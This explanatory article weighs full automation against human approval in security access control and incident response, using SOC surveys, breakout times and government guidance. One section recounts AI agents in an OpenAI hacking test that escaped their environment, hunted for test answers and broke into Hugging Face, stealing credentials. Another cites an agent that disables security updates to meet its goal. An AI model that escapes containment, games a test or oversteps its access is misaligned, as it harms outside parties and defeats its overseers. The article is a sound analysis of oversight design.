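# Fully automated security management by AI: the case for and against removing people from access control and incident response

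## What is being automated, and what removing people means

Security management consists of access control, which is deciding who may enter a place or use a computer system, and incident response, which is dealing with intruders who get in anyway. Guards, receptionists, system administrators and security analysts used to make nearly all of these decisions. Software now makes many of them, and AI systems that can investigate an incident and choose a response have raised the question of whether anyone needs to approve the rest.

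There are roughly three views. Some people would remove humans from the decisions altogether, mainly because attacks can move faster than staff do. Others would have a person approve every decision with serious consequences. A third group would decide action by action, based on how much damage a mistake does and how easily someone can undo it. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the decisions are, and most of them come up in one employee's working day.

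### A door and a login

A payroll clerk arrives at her office, holds her badge to a reader and looks into a camera. By presenting the badge, she claims to be employee 4417. Software turns the camera image into a list of numbers and scores its similarity to the record that the company stored when she joined. If the score clears a set threshold, the software accepts the claim. This check that she is who she claims to be is called authentication. The next step, authorisation, checks whether employee 4417 may enter this floor at this hour. If she may, the lock opens.

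No person took part in either decision. People had already enrolled her face, chosen the threshold and written the list of who may go where. If the door doesn't open for her, a person steps in, usually a guard or receptionist who checks her papers and lets her through.

Her login works the same way. She enters a password and confirms on her phone. The login system may also consider her device, her location and the time of day before it admits her, asks for more proof or refuses. A table of permissions lets her open the payroll files but not the legal department's. An administrator wrote the policy, and a help desk deals with the people it locks out.

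### Two ways to be wrong

A face matcher can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own record that it rejects. Changing the threshold to lower one rate raises the other, because scores from the two kinds of comparison overlap.

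Some invented numbers show the trade. Suppose comparisons between different people score 30 on average, comparisons of a person with their own record score 80, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. (Good modern systems separate the groups far better than this.)

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% (1 in 44) | 0.13% (1 in 741) |
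| 60 | 0.13% (1 in 741) | 2.3% (1 in 44) |
| 70 | 0.003% (1 in about 31,600) | 16% (1 in 6) |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 makes successful impostors about 43 times rarer but turns away seven times as many genuine staff. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what is behind the door. The matcher has no information about that, so somebody has to choose the threshold.

The clerk's badge names one record, so the software makes a single comparison, which is called one-to-one verification. A door with a camera and no badge reader has to search the whole staff list for a match, which is called one-to-many identification, and each record searched adds another chance of error. If the false match rate is *f*, the list holds *N* people and the comparisons are independent, a stranger matches at least one record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 2,000 employees, that probability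 is 93% at a threshold of 60 and still about 6% at 70. Identification therefore needs a much stricter threshold than verification to give the same protection, and a stricter threshold refuses more staff.

Identification also includes using cameras to find banned people in a crowd. A false match in this case stops an innocent visitor instead of admitting an impostor, so the errors harm different people even at the same rate.

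### A suspicious login

At 2:10 the next morning, someone signs in with the clerk's password from a country where she has never worked and sets her mailbox to forward every message to an outside address. Handling this is called incident response, and it normally goes through a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems.

The first step is an alert, which a detection tool raises when it judges an event odd enough to report. Software makes most of these judgments. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a sponsored survey of 444 security professionals by the training company SANS, found that 86% named alerts from software on laptops and servers as a trigger for a response, 78% named automated alerts from the central log system, and 77% named reports from users.

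Triage means deciding whether an alert deserves attention. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, say this usually falls to the most junior analysts, called tier 1. Many organisations outsource off-hours monitoring, so the analyst on duty then may work for a contractor. The size of the workload seems uncertain. Mohsin and colleagues cite a study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and analysts ignored two thirds of them. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey for the vendor Prophet Security, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day.

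Investigation means finding out what happened and how far it went. A tier 2 analyst checks whether the clerk is travelling, whether the device is familiar and what else the account accessed, then decides whether this is an intrusion.

Containment stops an attack from spreading. The analyst, or software with the analyst's consent, disables the account, ends its open sessions and perhaps cuts the clerk's laptop off from the network. If the clerk was actually finishing the payroll from her hotel while on holiday, this is false containment, and some of her colleagues may be paid late.

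Recovery involves resetting the password, deleting the forwarding rule, correcting any altered bank details and re-enabling the account. Senior staff make the larger decisions, especially in a ransomware attack, where whole systems may need rebuilding. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, government guidance from 2026, allows AI to trigger recovery actions automatically but calls for human approval of destructive or irreversible ones, such as restoring a system or rolling back data.

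### Rules, classifiers and agents

Three kinds of software do this work, often in layers, and people use "AI" loosely for all three.

Fixed rules are the oldest form of automation. A firewall, the filter between a network and the outside world, drops traffic that fits a written description. A scripted playbook applies fixed rules to incident response. For example, if the malware detector flags a laptop, the playbook isolates the laptop and opens a ticket. Anyone who can read the rules knows beforehand what they will do. But Mohsin and colleagues note that predefined rules often fail to adapt to attack patterns that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

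Trained classifiers learn from past examples to score new cases. They include the face matcher and software that rates a login's risk from 0 to 100. A classifier only produces the score. As with the door, someone has to set the threshold for acting on it, such as blocking any login that scores above 90.

Agents based on language models are the newest form of automation. The Australian Signals Directorate defines agentic AI as systems that plan, decide and act towards a goal, with access to tools and data, whereas a chatbot only answers prompts. To investigate the two o'clock login, an agent could look in the clerk's calendar, find a flight booking, read a help-desk ticket about a lost phone and check whether her badge opened an office door that evening. It could then choose between asking for more proof, ending the session, disabling the account and waking an analyst. A playbook can perform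 any of these steps, but only in combinations that its author wrote down.

The drawback of that flexibility is that nobody can list an agent's behaviour in advance, and an attacker may have written some of the text it reads. The agent also needs access to the data. The badge log in this example usually belongs to a different team, and Crowley found that few organisations fully combine the monitoring of buildings with that of computers.

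Some designs split the work between a language model and conventional code. *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?*, a 2026 post by the security vendor Kaspersky, describes one in which the model handles triage and investigation, while code that behaves the same way every time controls whether to isolate a machine or end a session.

### Four jobs for people

Fully automated security is, in one sense, not new. A firewall blocks traffic all day without anyone's approval, and the clerk's door opened without anyone watching. But people were still involved in both. They do four different jobs around an automated decision, and a proposal to remove people can mean removing them from any of the four.

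| Job | At the door | After the suspicious login |
|---|---|---|
| Setting policy | Choosing the threshold and the list of who may enter | Deciding which accounts software may disable, and on what evidence |
| Approving an action | A guard presses the button that opens the door | An analyst confirms before the account is disabled |
| Watching and interrupting | A guard follows the cameras and can override the lock | An analyst sees the account go off and can restore it |
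| Hearing appeals, repairing mistakes | Reception checks the papers of someone the door refused | The help desk gives the clerk her account back |

A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or undo the action. Full automation means that no one approves or watches individual decisions. People may still write the policy and repair the damage, as they do with the clerk's door.

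Even ambitious schemes keep some of these jobs. Mohsin and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for a SOC, from Level 0, where analysts do everything by hand, to Level 4. At Level 2, software may prepare to isolate a machine but needs an analyst's consent before it acts on a critical server. At Level 3, it isolates compromised machines by itself and calls on analysts for unusual cases. At Level 4, it hunts for threats, contains ransomware and starts recovery unaided. Analysts no longer approve actions or monitor them live, but they still set policy and audit the software's decisions from time to time.

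A bolder proposal would also automate the appeal, so that a locked-out clerk would have to appeal to another program. That is a much bigger step than saving an analyst a click, though both are called removing the human. The terminology can also be confusing. Mohsin and colleagues label their Level 3 "human-in-the-loop" but describe analysts who supervise and intervene only when needed, which is human-on-the-loop.

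### Automation by stage and by degree

Levels like these rate automation on a single scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a human factors paper, separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree on a ten-step scale. Near the bottom, the computer only offers options. In the middle, it acts if the human approves, and one step further up, it acts unless the human vetoes in time. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the human.

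Consent and veto rules differ in what happens when nobody is paying attention. If the analyst is asleep at ten past two, a consent rule leaves the intruder inside the mailbox, while a veto rule locks the account whether or not the alert was right. A paper on aviation by MITRE, an American research organisation, draws the same distinction between a mode in which the human concurs with the system's action and one in which the human can only veto it.

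The clerk's door is highly automated in all four functions. The response to her incident is automated unevenly. Software gathers the logs and does much of the analysis, a person makes the decision, and software may then carry out a dozen changes on a single click. An organisation could automate the decision too and leave the other three functions as they were. Software could also make a decision that a person carries out, such as when it decides that a visitor must leave and a guard walks him out.

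A single autonomy score does not capture this. Mohsin and colleagues define autonomy as A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the trust the system has earned, all between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Human involvement is 1 − A. The formula gives sensible results in clear-cut cases. With both weights at one half, blocking a known malicious address (say C = 0.1, R = 0.2, T = 0.9) gives an autonomy of 0.985, while investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw (C = 0.9, R = 0.9, T = 0.2) gives 0.28. Both figures fall within the ranges they propose for those tasks.

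But when trust reaches 1, the risk term drops out and the formula allows full autonomy for any action, however destructive. Many people would still want a person to approve the deletion of a company's backups, no matter how good the system's record. A human involvement value of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because a manager could take it to mean that analysts should approve half the actions or watch all of them.

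### How far organisations have gone

Automated systems routinely make repetitive, low-stakes security decisions without human involvement, such as unlocking doors, accepting logins, blocking traffic at a firewall, filtering spam and quarantining known malware. Many figures are available on the automation of higher-stakes decisions in incident response, but nearly all come from companies that sell security automation, and the answers vary with the wording of the question.

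Kohgadai reports that 40% of 250 respondents use AI of any kind in their SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. In the SANS survey, 79% use AI tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The two surveys' results probably differ less than these figures suggest, since much of the 79% consists of analysts using a tool on their own initiative.

Letting the software act on its own is rarer. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a vendor survey, 14% of respondents said that AI in their SOC can act independently, including taking some remediation actions. Another 70% allow it to act only with human approval, and 13% let it only make recommendations. Darktrace surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025, so the numbers are about a year old. Among chief information security officers, 18% reported independent action, compared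 with 9% of threat analysts, who work more closely with the tools. Taking some actions independently, possibly while an analyst watches, is also well short of full automation.

THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports a higher figure from a survey by the vendor Kai, in which 32% of organisations allow automated remediation without human approval. The surrounding questions are about finding and ranking software weaknesses, so "remediation" there probably means fixing a flaw before anyone exploits it, which is a different decision from locking out an employee.

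Few organisations describe their whole security operation as autonomous. Mitra's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, a post for the vendor Splunk, cites research by the analyst firm Omdia in which 84% of organisations call their approach AI-assisted or AI-augmented rather than fully autonomous. The other 16% may include teams that use little or no AI, so the fully autonomous share could be much lower than 16%. In the same research, 56% believed they could become fully autonomous within three years.

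Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), a vendor's poll of 100 security leaders, also found more support for automation than readiness for it. Of those polled, 84% agreed that AI agents should do first-line SOC work, but 22% were ready to automate it fully. Kaspersky, which also sells security products, gives no percentages but reports that practitioners do well with AI that adds background to alerts and filters out noise, while very few organisations have earned a meaningful return from letting it decide and respond.

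## The case for removing people from security decisions

Most organisations that use AI against intruders still require an analyst to approve its response. People who want to end that practice make four arguments. Attackers now move faster than anyone can approve a response. There are more alerts than staff can read. Software applies the same standard at all hours. And anyone allowed to make exceptions may make a bad one because they are tired, bribed or under pressure from their boss.

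The argument for removing people can hold even if software's judgment is no better than a good analyst's. Suppose someone logs in to a payroll clerk's account at 2:10 a.m. and the login looks suspicious. If software locks the account at 2:11 and the login was the clerk's own, she makes an annoyed call from her hotel. If the login was an intruder's and an excellent analyst locks the account at 2:50, the intruder has had forty minutes with her mailbox. A hasty decision can be better than a careful one when mistakes do little harm and delay does a lot, and advocates think delay is becoming more harmful.

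### Twenty-nine minutes and 27 seconds

A common measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the time between first getting into a network and moving to another machine inside it. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025. It calls that a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

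The figures come from CrowdStrike's own threat hunters and analysts, so they describe only intrusions that the company noticed. Attackers stopped at the first machine have no breakout time, so the average excludes them. CrowdStrike's announcement also omits the number of intrusions and the spread around the average. The company sells automated protection, so it benefits when buyers conclude that people are too slow. The figures could still be accurate, but they are weak evidence about the typical attack on the typical organisation.

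The average and fastest breakout times also support different conclusions. Suppose detection takes two minutes, software takes three more to assemble the evidence, and an analyst on duty takes five to read it and approve the response. The response is finished after ten minutes, 19 minutes before the average breakout. It comes too late if the alert sits in a queue for half an hour or no analyst is on duty. So a 29-minute average is a good argument for round-the-clock staffing and automated investigation, but a weaker one for removing human approval. How much weaker depends on how many breakouts take less than ten minutes, which can't be determined from the average.

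Against a 27-second breakout, no approval process works at all. But it is not obvious that automatic containment works either.

### Containment in 128 seconds

Attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security software, is one of the better documented examples of automatic containment. Microsoft says it works in three steps.

1. It collects signals from laptops, logins, email and cloud applications, and joins those that seem to belong to the same attack into a single incident. A strange login, a new forwarding rule and an odd program on a laptop might each be innocent, but the combination is harder to explain away. The models that do this include decision trees, neural networks and small language models.
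2. It works out which accounts and devices the attacker controls and is using to spread.
3. It contains them. It can disable an account, or leave the account alive and have protected machines refuse it. It can cut a laptop off from nearly everything except the security services that staff need to investigate it. It can also block traffic to and from a suspect device.

Microsoft says it holds these containment actions to at least 99% precision, measured on production data, which would mean that up to one containment in 100 is false. It also says it tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually. The precision standard doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses, and Microsoft's own models and experts decide which detections count as correct. Customers' staff can undo every action, which puts a human on the loop while an analyst is watching, but containment is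 fully automated the rest of the time.

Microsoft presents a 2026 incident at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, as a success for the feature. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. Two detection engines raised alarms within the same second. The software decided to isolate the laptop 102 seconds after the first alarm and finished isolating it 26 seconds later. Nobody at QNET had to do anything during those 128 seconds, and the attack went no further.

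The 128 seconds are counted from the first alarm, which may have come well after the attack began. Microsoft's account says in one place that the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, and in another that it happened at about 09:23, so the attacker may have had anywhere from two minutes to nearly an hour. Even 128 seconds is almost five times as long as CrowdStrike's fastest breakout. An attacker that fast would have reached another machine before either the software or the analyst could stop it. The 27-second case is an argument for controls that are in place before the attack, such as a network layout that prevents a payroll laptop from reaching other machines.

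Microsoft also picked the case. One success can't show how often the feature misses an attack or cuts off a healthy laptop, or what would have happened without it. Microsoft suggests that waiting for a human could have let the attacker steal passwords and gain lasting access. That is possible, but an analyst at her desk with the same evidence at 09:25:02 might have taken the same action within a minute. The case was also fairly easy because it involved one workstation and an action that staff could reverse.

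### Floods

The speed argument is strongest for denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker sends a website or network so much junk traffic that real users can't get through. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic for a large part of the web, says it automatically stopped 18.2 million such attacks at the network level in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8,200 an hour. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) noted that some record-breaking attacks had lasted 35 seconds, so they would have ended before an analyst could open the alert and approve a response.

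Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* describes a DDoS attack of 31.4 terabits per second, which Cloudflare called the largest ever publicly disclosed, according to PC Gamer's *An unprecedented bombardment* (2026). The previous record attack, at 29.7 terabits per second, hit an average of 15,000 network ports every second and varied the features of its traffic to make filtering harder. Cloudflare (2025) says its systems detected and stopped that attack without any human involvement.

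The case for full automation here doesn't rest only on figures from Cloudflare, which sells this protection and counts its own successes. The volume of traffic is strong evidence of an attack, so the software rarely has to infer anyone's intentions. It discards only traffic that fits a pattern, and only while the filter is in place. Genuine visitors caught by the filter can usually reload the page a few minutes later. Telling an attack from a rush for concert tickets is harder, and some attacks last long enough for people to step in, including one of nearly 50 hours that Cloudflare reported.

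Locking an employee out differs in most of these respects. The evidence is often ambiguous, because an intruder using a stolen password looks a lot like the employee. The lockout also lasts until somebody reverses it. Success against floods is therefore little reason to trust software with accounts.

### Eighty-three shifts a day

The argument that people can't keep up with the volume of alerts usually starts from a figure like the one in Help Net Security's *Why SOCs are moving toward autonomous security operations in 2026*, which reports that the average mid-sized company's security team processed over 4,000 alerts a day in late 2025. At ten minutes each, 4,000 alerts take about 667 hours to investigate, or 83 eight-hour shifts every day. No mid-sized company has that many analysts reading alerts each day, so most alerts are read briefly or not at all.

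The article reads like vendor advocacy and gives no source for the number. At the median of roughly 100 a day in Prophet Security's survey, the same work would take 17 hours, or about two shifts. The argument is fairly weak at that volume, though it would be overwhelming at the article's number.

Even at 4,000 alerts a day, the arithmetic mostly supports automating investigation. If software investigated every alert and concluded that 1% called for containment, people would have 40 decisions a day to make. At five minutes each, with the evidence already laid out, those would take an analyst three hours and 20 minutes. If 5% of alerts called for containment, the work would take about 17 hours. An organisation could therefore remove nearly all of the 83 shifts and still have a person approve every containment.

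One complication is that closing an alert is also a decision, and if software wrongly dismisses a real attack, no approver ever sees it. An organisation that automates investigation therefore relies on software to catch attacks, even if people still decide whom to lock out. Another is that the 40 decisions aren't confined to office hours. Keeping one approver on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness. For a small company, that staffing requirement may be the main reason to let software act at night.

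### One standard at every hour

People apply security rules inconsistently. A guard who has greeted a clerk every morning for years will probably let her in without her badge, and may do the same the day after she is fired. An analyst may close an alert at the end of a night shift that he would have pursued at the start. Attackers exploit this discretion, for instance by phoning a help desk and talking someone into resetting a password. A door controller applies the same rules to everyone and cannot be bribed.

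A person still writes an automated system's list of who may enter, and an attacker can bribe that person. Executives can also still press for exceptions. Microsoft lets customers exempt particular users, devices and network addresses from attack disruption, although it advises against doing so. An executive who might once have overruled an analyst during a single incident can now ask for a standing exemption. That is still some improvement, because an auditor can read a list of exemptions more easily than reconstruct a phone call. In these cases, automation replaces many small decisions with a few large ones, which an organisation can examine but which do more harm when they are wrong.

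Because automation applies rules consistently, a bad rule affects every case it covers, whereas a tired analyst's mistake affects one. For example, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing their hacking skills in what it believed was a sealed environment. The agents escaped and went looking for the answers to the test. Security vendors had warned for years about attacks that run at machine speed. This was a real example, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of it.

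The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report with noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes the victim's reconstruction. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside OpenAI's research network. On-call staff link it to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI's responders find that someone has taken over an internal software store. They rebuild it, and testing resumes. |
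| 9 July, 02:28 | The first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction takes place, still outside its systems. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents read internal data from a Hugging Face server. |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face servers. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last action takes place, after Hugging Face's security team cuts network access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
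| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learns that Hugging Face has already replaced two of them. |

The agents were fast. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Citing an OpenAI conference talk, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

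But slow approval doesn't seem to have been Hugging Face's main problem. The agents were inside its systems for about 58 hours, so a ten-minute wait for an analyst's approval would have made little difference. According to noze, several layers of security software had produced signals, but the alerts weren't given a high enough severity rating. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. SANS likewise describes probes that individually fell below the threshold for escalation. Containment software that acts only at 99% confidence would probably not have acted either. Lowering the threshold might have caught the agents earlier but also locked out more legitimate users.

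Automated investigation did help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models sorting through security data first detected the attack. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. The first models they tried, from commercial providers, refused the work because the attack commands in the logs looked like hacking, so the team ran an open model on its own computers. Hugging Face also changed its alerting to involve people sooner, not to remove them. A serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

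The events on OpenAI's side are better evidence for automatic action. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first move to stop the tests. During that time, agents stole more credentials, read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, and took full control of a server. A rule that suspended the tests at the first alert could have prevented much of this, and a false alarm would only have delayed the tests.

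The decision on 27 June makes it harder to justify requiring a person to approve each stop. Staff looked at a genuine warning, had the context to understand it and let the test run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts several such warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because scanning a network is ordinary behaviour in a hacking test, and a rule strict enough to stop this one might have stopped many harmless ones. But pausing an experiment causes little disruption, so those extra stops seem acceptable.

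### Where advocates keep people

Advocates of autonomous defence often sound more radical than their proposals. Joe Slowik, who directs cybersecurity alerting strategy at Dataminr, told a London conference in June 2026 that "human-only solutions are doomed to fail", according to Infosecurity Magazine. His main example was about slow investigation. Attackers exploited a software flaw within hours, while a team without AI might have needed days to write a report on it. He ended by saying that humans would still make decisions, with AI helping them keep up.

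In *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*, IBM's John Velisaris compares analysts to airline pilots, who let the autopilot fly and take over in limited situations. He thinks analysts should take over when a threat is new. He says automation often stalls before that point because a playbook lacks information it needs. For example, a playbook may have permission to quarantine any infected machine that isn't a server, but it can't act until it has established whether the machine is one. IBM's agents infer this from details such as the machine's name and its place in the network. That saves an analyst from having to look it up, but if the inference is wrong, the agent could take a critical server offline.

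Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues for autonomous defence on four conditions: the software must have good information about what it is protecting, its powers must start small, staff must be able to reverse its actions quickly, and they must be able to see why it acted. People would set the limits, check the results and step in when the system behaves unexpectedly. The article most sharply criticises analysts who approve automated decisions without the context to judge them, calling this a liability rather than oversight. If approval often works like that, removing it would reduce safety less than it appears to.

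## The case for keeping a person in every consequential decision

Many supporters of human approval dislike rubber-stamping as much as critics of human approval do. Deon Smal, who runs the South African security company Cyber Insight, argues in a press release on ITWeb that an approver needs the evidence, the business context and the authority to make a useful decision. Supporters want such an approver to agree before software takes any action with serious consequences, such as disabling an account, barring a tenant from her building or wiping a server. They are generally happy to let software sort alerts and gather evidence.

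### A payment run at four o'clock

In an example from Smal's company, an account used to approve supplier payments shows suspicious activity shortly before a payment run. Blocking the session could stop a thief, disabling the account could stop legitimate work, and doing nothing is also risky.

Suppose it is 3:20 on a Friday and payments go out at 4:00. Someone has logged in to the finance manager's account from an unfamiliar laptop, changed the bank details of three suppliers and raised the account's payment limit. This looks like payment fraud, so a good detector should raise an alarm. But a person reviewing the alarm could learn things that aren't in the logs.

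| What the software detects | What could make it innocent | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| A new laptop | IT replaced the manager's laptop this morning | Her usual laptop is open on her desk and she is in a meeting |
| New bank details for three suppliers | The suppliers merged last month and wrote to finance about it | A supplier says on the phone that it hasn't changed banks |
| A higher payment limit | The finance director agreed to it at lunch | The finance director has never heard of it |

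Two or three phone calls would probably settle the matter. The reviewer only has to find out something the logs leave out, so she doesn't need to be better than the software at reading them. What she finds may point towards fraud as easily as away from it.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers who worked inside a security operations centre found that analysts repeatedly gathered evidence from several systems, but that the final decision depended on their knowledge of the organisation. The researchers built an AI assistant to assemble the evidence and told analysts to treat its output as support for a decision, not as a verdict. The researchers gave it to colleagues only once they were themselves comfortable closing tickets based on its output, so the need for local knowledge may be less of an obstacle to automation in routine cases. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert triage,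 adds that organisations change their criteria for judging alerts over time, which leaves a fixed automated policy out of date.

The value of human review depends largely on who the reviewer is. A contractor who monitors dozens of companies overnight has probably never heard of the finance manager, and may have less information about her employer than software connected to its calendars and IT records. Her colleagues in finance have the context, so the request for approval has to go to them.

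The company could also give the software more context. A record of this morning's laptop replacement would explain the new device without a phone call. But connecting the software to personnel files, contracts and private messages would let an attacker who gained control of it read those too. Some facts, like the conversation at lunch, aren't in any record.

### Cases outside the tests

Developers train and test detectors mostly on past attacks, so a low error rate on those attacks is weak evidence of how a detector will handle a new kind. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work. It lists recognizing threats unlike anything in the AI's training data among analysts' contributions.

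New situations can also be mundane. In *AI in the SOC*, Rowe presents the views of Dan Petrillo of the security company BlueVoyant, whose examples include a firewall update that breaks the software reading the firewall's logs. If the alerts stop as a result, the network looks safe, but an analyst who remembers the update might wonder why there are no alerts.

Software can be confident and wrong, which weakens the common compromise of letting it act when it is confident and pass doubtful cases to a person. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six government agencies warn that developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise questions beyond their knowledge. An escalation rule based on the model's confidence may therefore fail in the cases it is meant to catch. A rule that a person must approve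 every account closure still works because it depends only on the action. The agencies likewise want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

People also miss new attacks, so the argument for keeping them involved depends on analysts handling unfamiliar cases better than software does. This is plausible, but showing it would require comparing the two directly on such cases.

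### The person on the other side of the lock

A lockout may do irreversible harm, even though security staff often call it reversible because one click restores the account. If a finance manager gets her account back at six on a Friday evening, her suppliers still go unpaid over the weekend, and a small one may miss its own payroll. A tenant locked out by her building's facial recognition system at midnight in January, or a claimant who can't access her benefits on the day her rent is due, may suffer lasting harm before anyone reviews the case.

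Supporters say people who are locked out are owed a hearing by someone who can change the decision. One reason is accuracy, since the person locked out often knows the fact that would settle the matter and has every incentive to mention it. But the argument doesn't rest entirely on accuracy. Even if the software is right 999 times in 1,000, the person it wrongly locks out has a legitimate complaint if she can reach only a receptionist who reads the decision off a screen and has no power to change it.

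This argument supports a fast appeal more clearly than it supports approval beforehand. A payroll clerk locked out while at her hotel gets a hearing if she can reach someone within ten minutes who can restore her access. Approval beforehand matters more for the tenant, because an appeal heard on Monday doesn't help her on Friday night. Hearings also need safeguards, since intruders will request them too.

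Irreversible harm can also be a reason to act without waiting for approval. Smal's company points out that restoring someone's access is a different problem from recovering information that has already left the organisation. Supporters of approval therefore have to explain what happens to the data while the approver decides.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The most authoritative support for human approval comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two American agencies and one each from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Their advice covers AI agents in general, not only those that do security work, and sorts the risks into five groups:

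- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's access and approves payments.
- Design and configuration: the system is badly set up. For instance, it may check an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as turning off security updates because they require restarts and its job is to keep a system running.
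- Structure: one agent's error spreads to other agents that accept it as true.
- Accountability: several agents contribute to a wrong decision, and staff can't work out which one caused it.

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. They recommend requiring human approval for actions where errors would have serious consequences, including system resets and the deletion of critical records. They also say a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, since an intruder could use an agent to destroy evidence. Until standards and testing methods mature, they recommend putting resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

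That ranking is hard to apply to incident response. Speed mostly improves efficiency when an agent handles invoices, but it may contain the risk when the agent handles an intrusion. Someone could therefore accept the agencies' priorities and still want automatic containment.

### Two Australian documents

The Australian Signals Directorate seems more favourable to automation in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, also from May 2026. It suggests using AI to run several response playbooks at machine speed across simultaneous incidents. But it still wants a person to approve "high impact or state-changing actions", and it limits autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. In uncertain cases, it says the AI should propose a response for human responders to review.

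The two documents differ on what an agent may access or change. An agent investigating a break-in reads login records and perhaps staff email, and it may be able to disable accounts. That is hard to describe as low-risk, non-sensitive work, so an organisation that took the Five Eyes advice literally would struggle to use agents for much of what the Australian agency encourages.

*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* also leaves unclear whether a person must approve each isolation of a laptop. Isolating a laptop is narrow and reversible, so it could run automatically if someone has preapproved it. But it also changes the state of a system, so it seems to need approval. One way to reconcile the two rules is to count a manager's signature on the playbook as the approval. A person would then approve a type of action once and may never see the individual cases, which is much less oversight than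 most supporters of human approval want.

The Five Eyes advice is slightly ambiguous, because its introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks while its conclusion recommends starting with them. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed the conclusion, advising organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy. The agency refers its readers to the Five Eyes advice, so it presumably sees no contradiction between the two documents.

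The Australian Signals Directorate has since become firmer about human approval. Its Information Security Manual, a set of recommended controls, used to advise configuring AI applications to flag risky actions for human approval, and each organisation defined which actions were risky. According to *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026), the manual now recommends that applications require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action, though organisations still have to work out which actions those are.

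### Approval without the wait

One objection is that requiring human approval brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act if limits are built in* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel says a company can automate the whole investigation and still have to wait for one person before it responds. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes an AI agent that went from looking for exposed credentials to extracting secrets in five minutes.

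Supporters of human approval can reply that much of the delay comes from poor preparation. Cyber Insight recommends agreeing beforehand who may authorise what, including when the usual contact can't be reached. In the payment example, the finance director could sign a rule that lets the duty analyst hold suspicious payments on her own authority but requires someone in finance to agree before she disables the manager's account. The analyst would then already know at 3:20 whose approval she needed.

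On-call staff cover nights and weekends. A small company that can't afford a permanent night shift can still have two people take turns being on call, although someone who has to wake up and open a laptop won't decide anything within five minutes.

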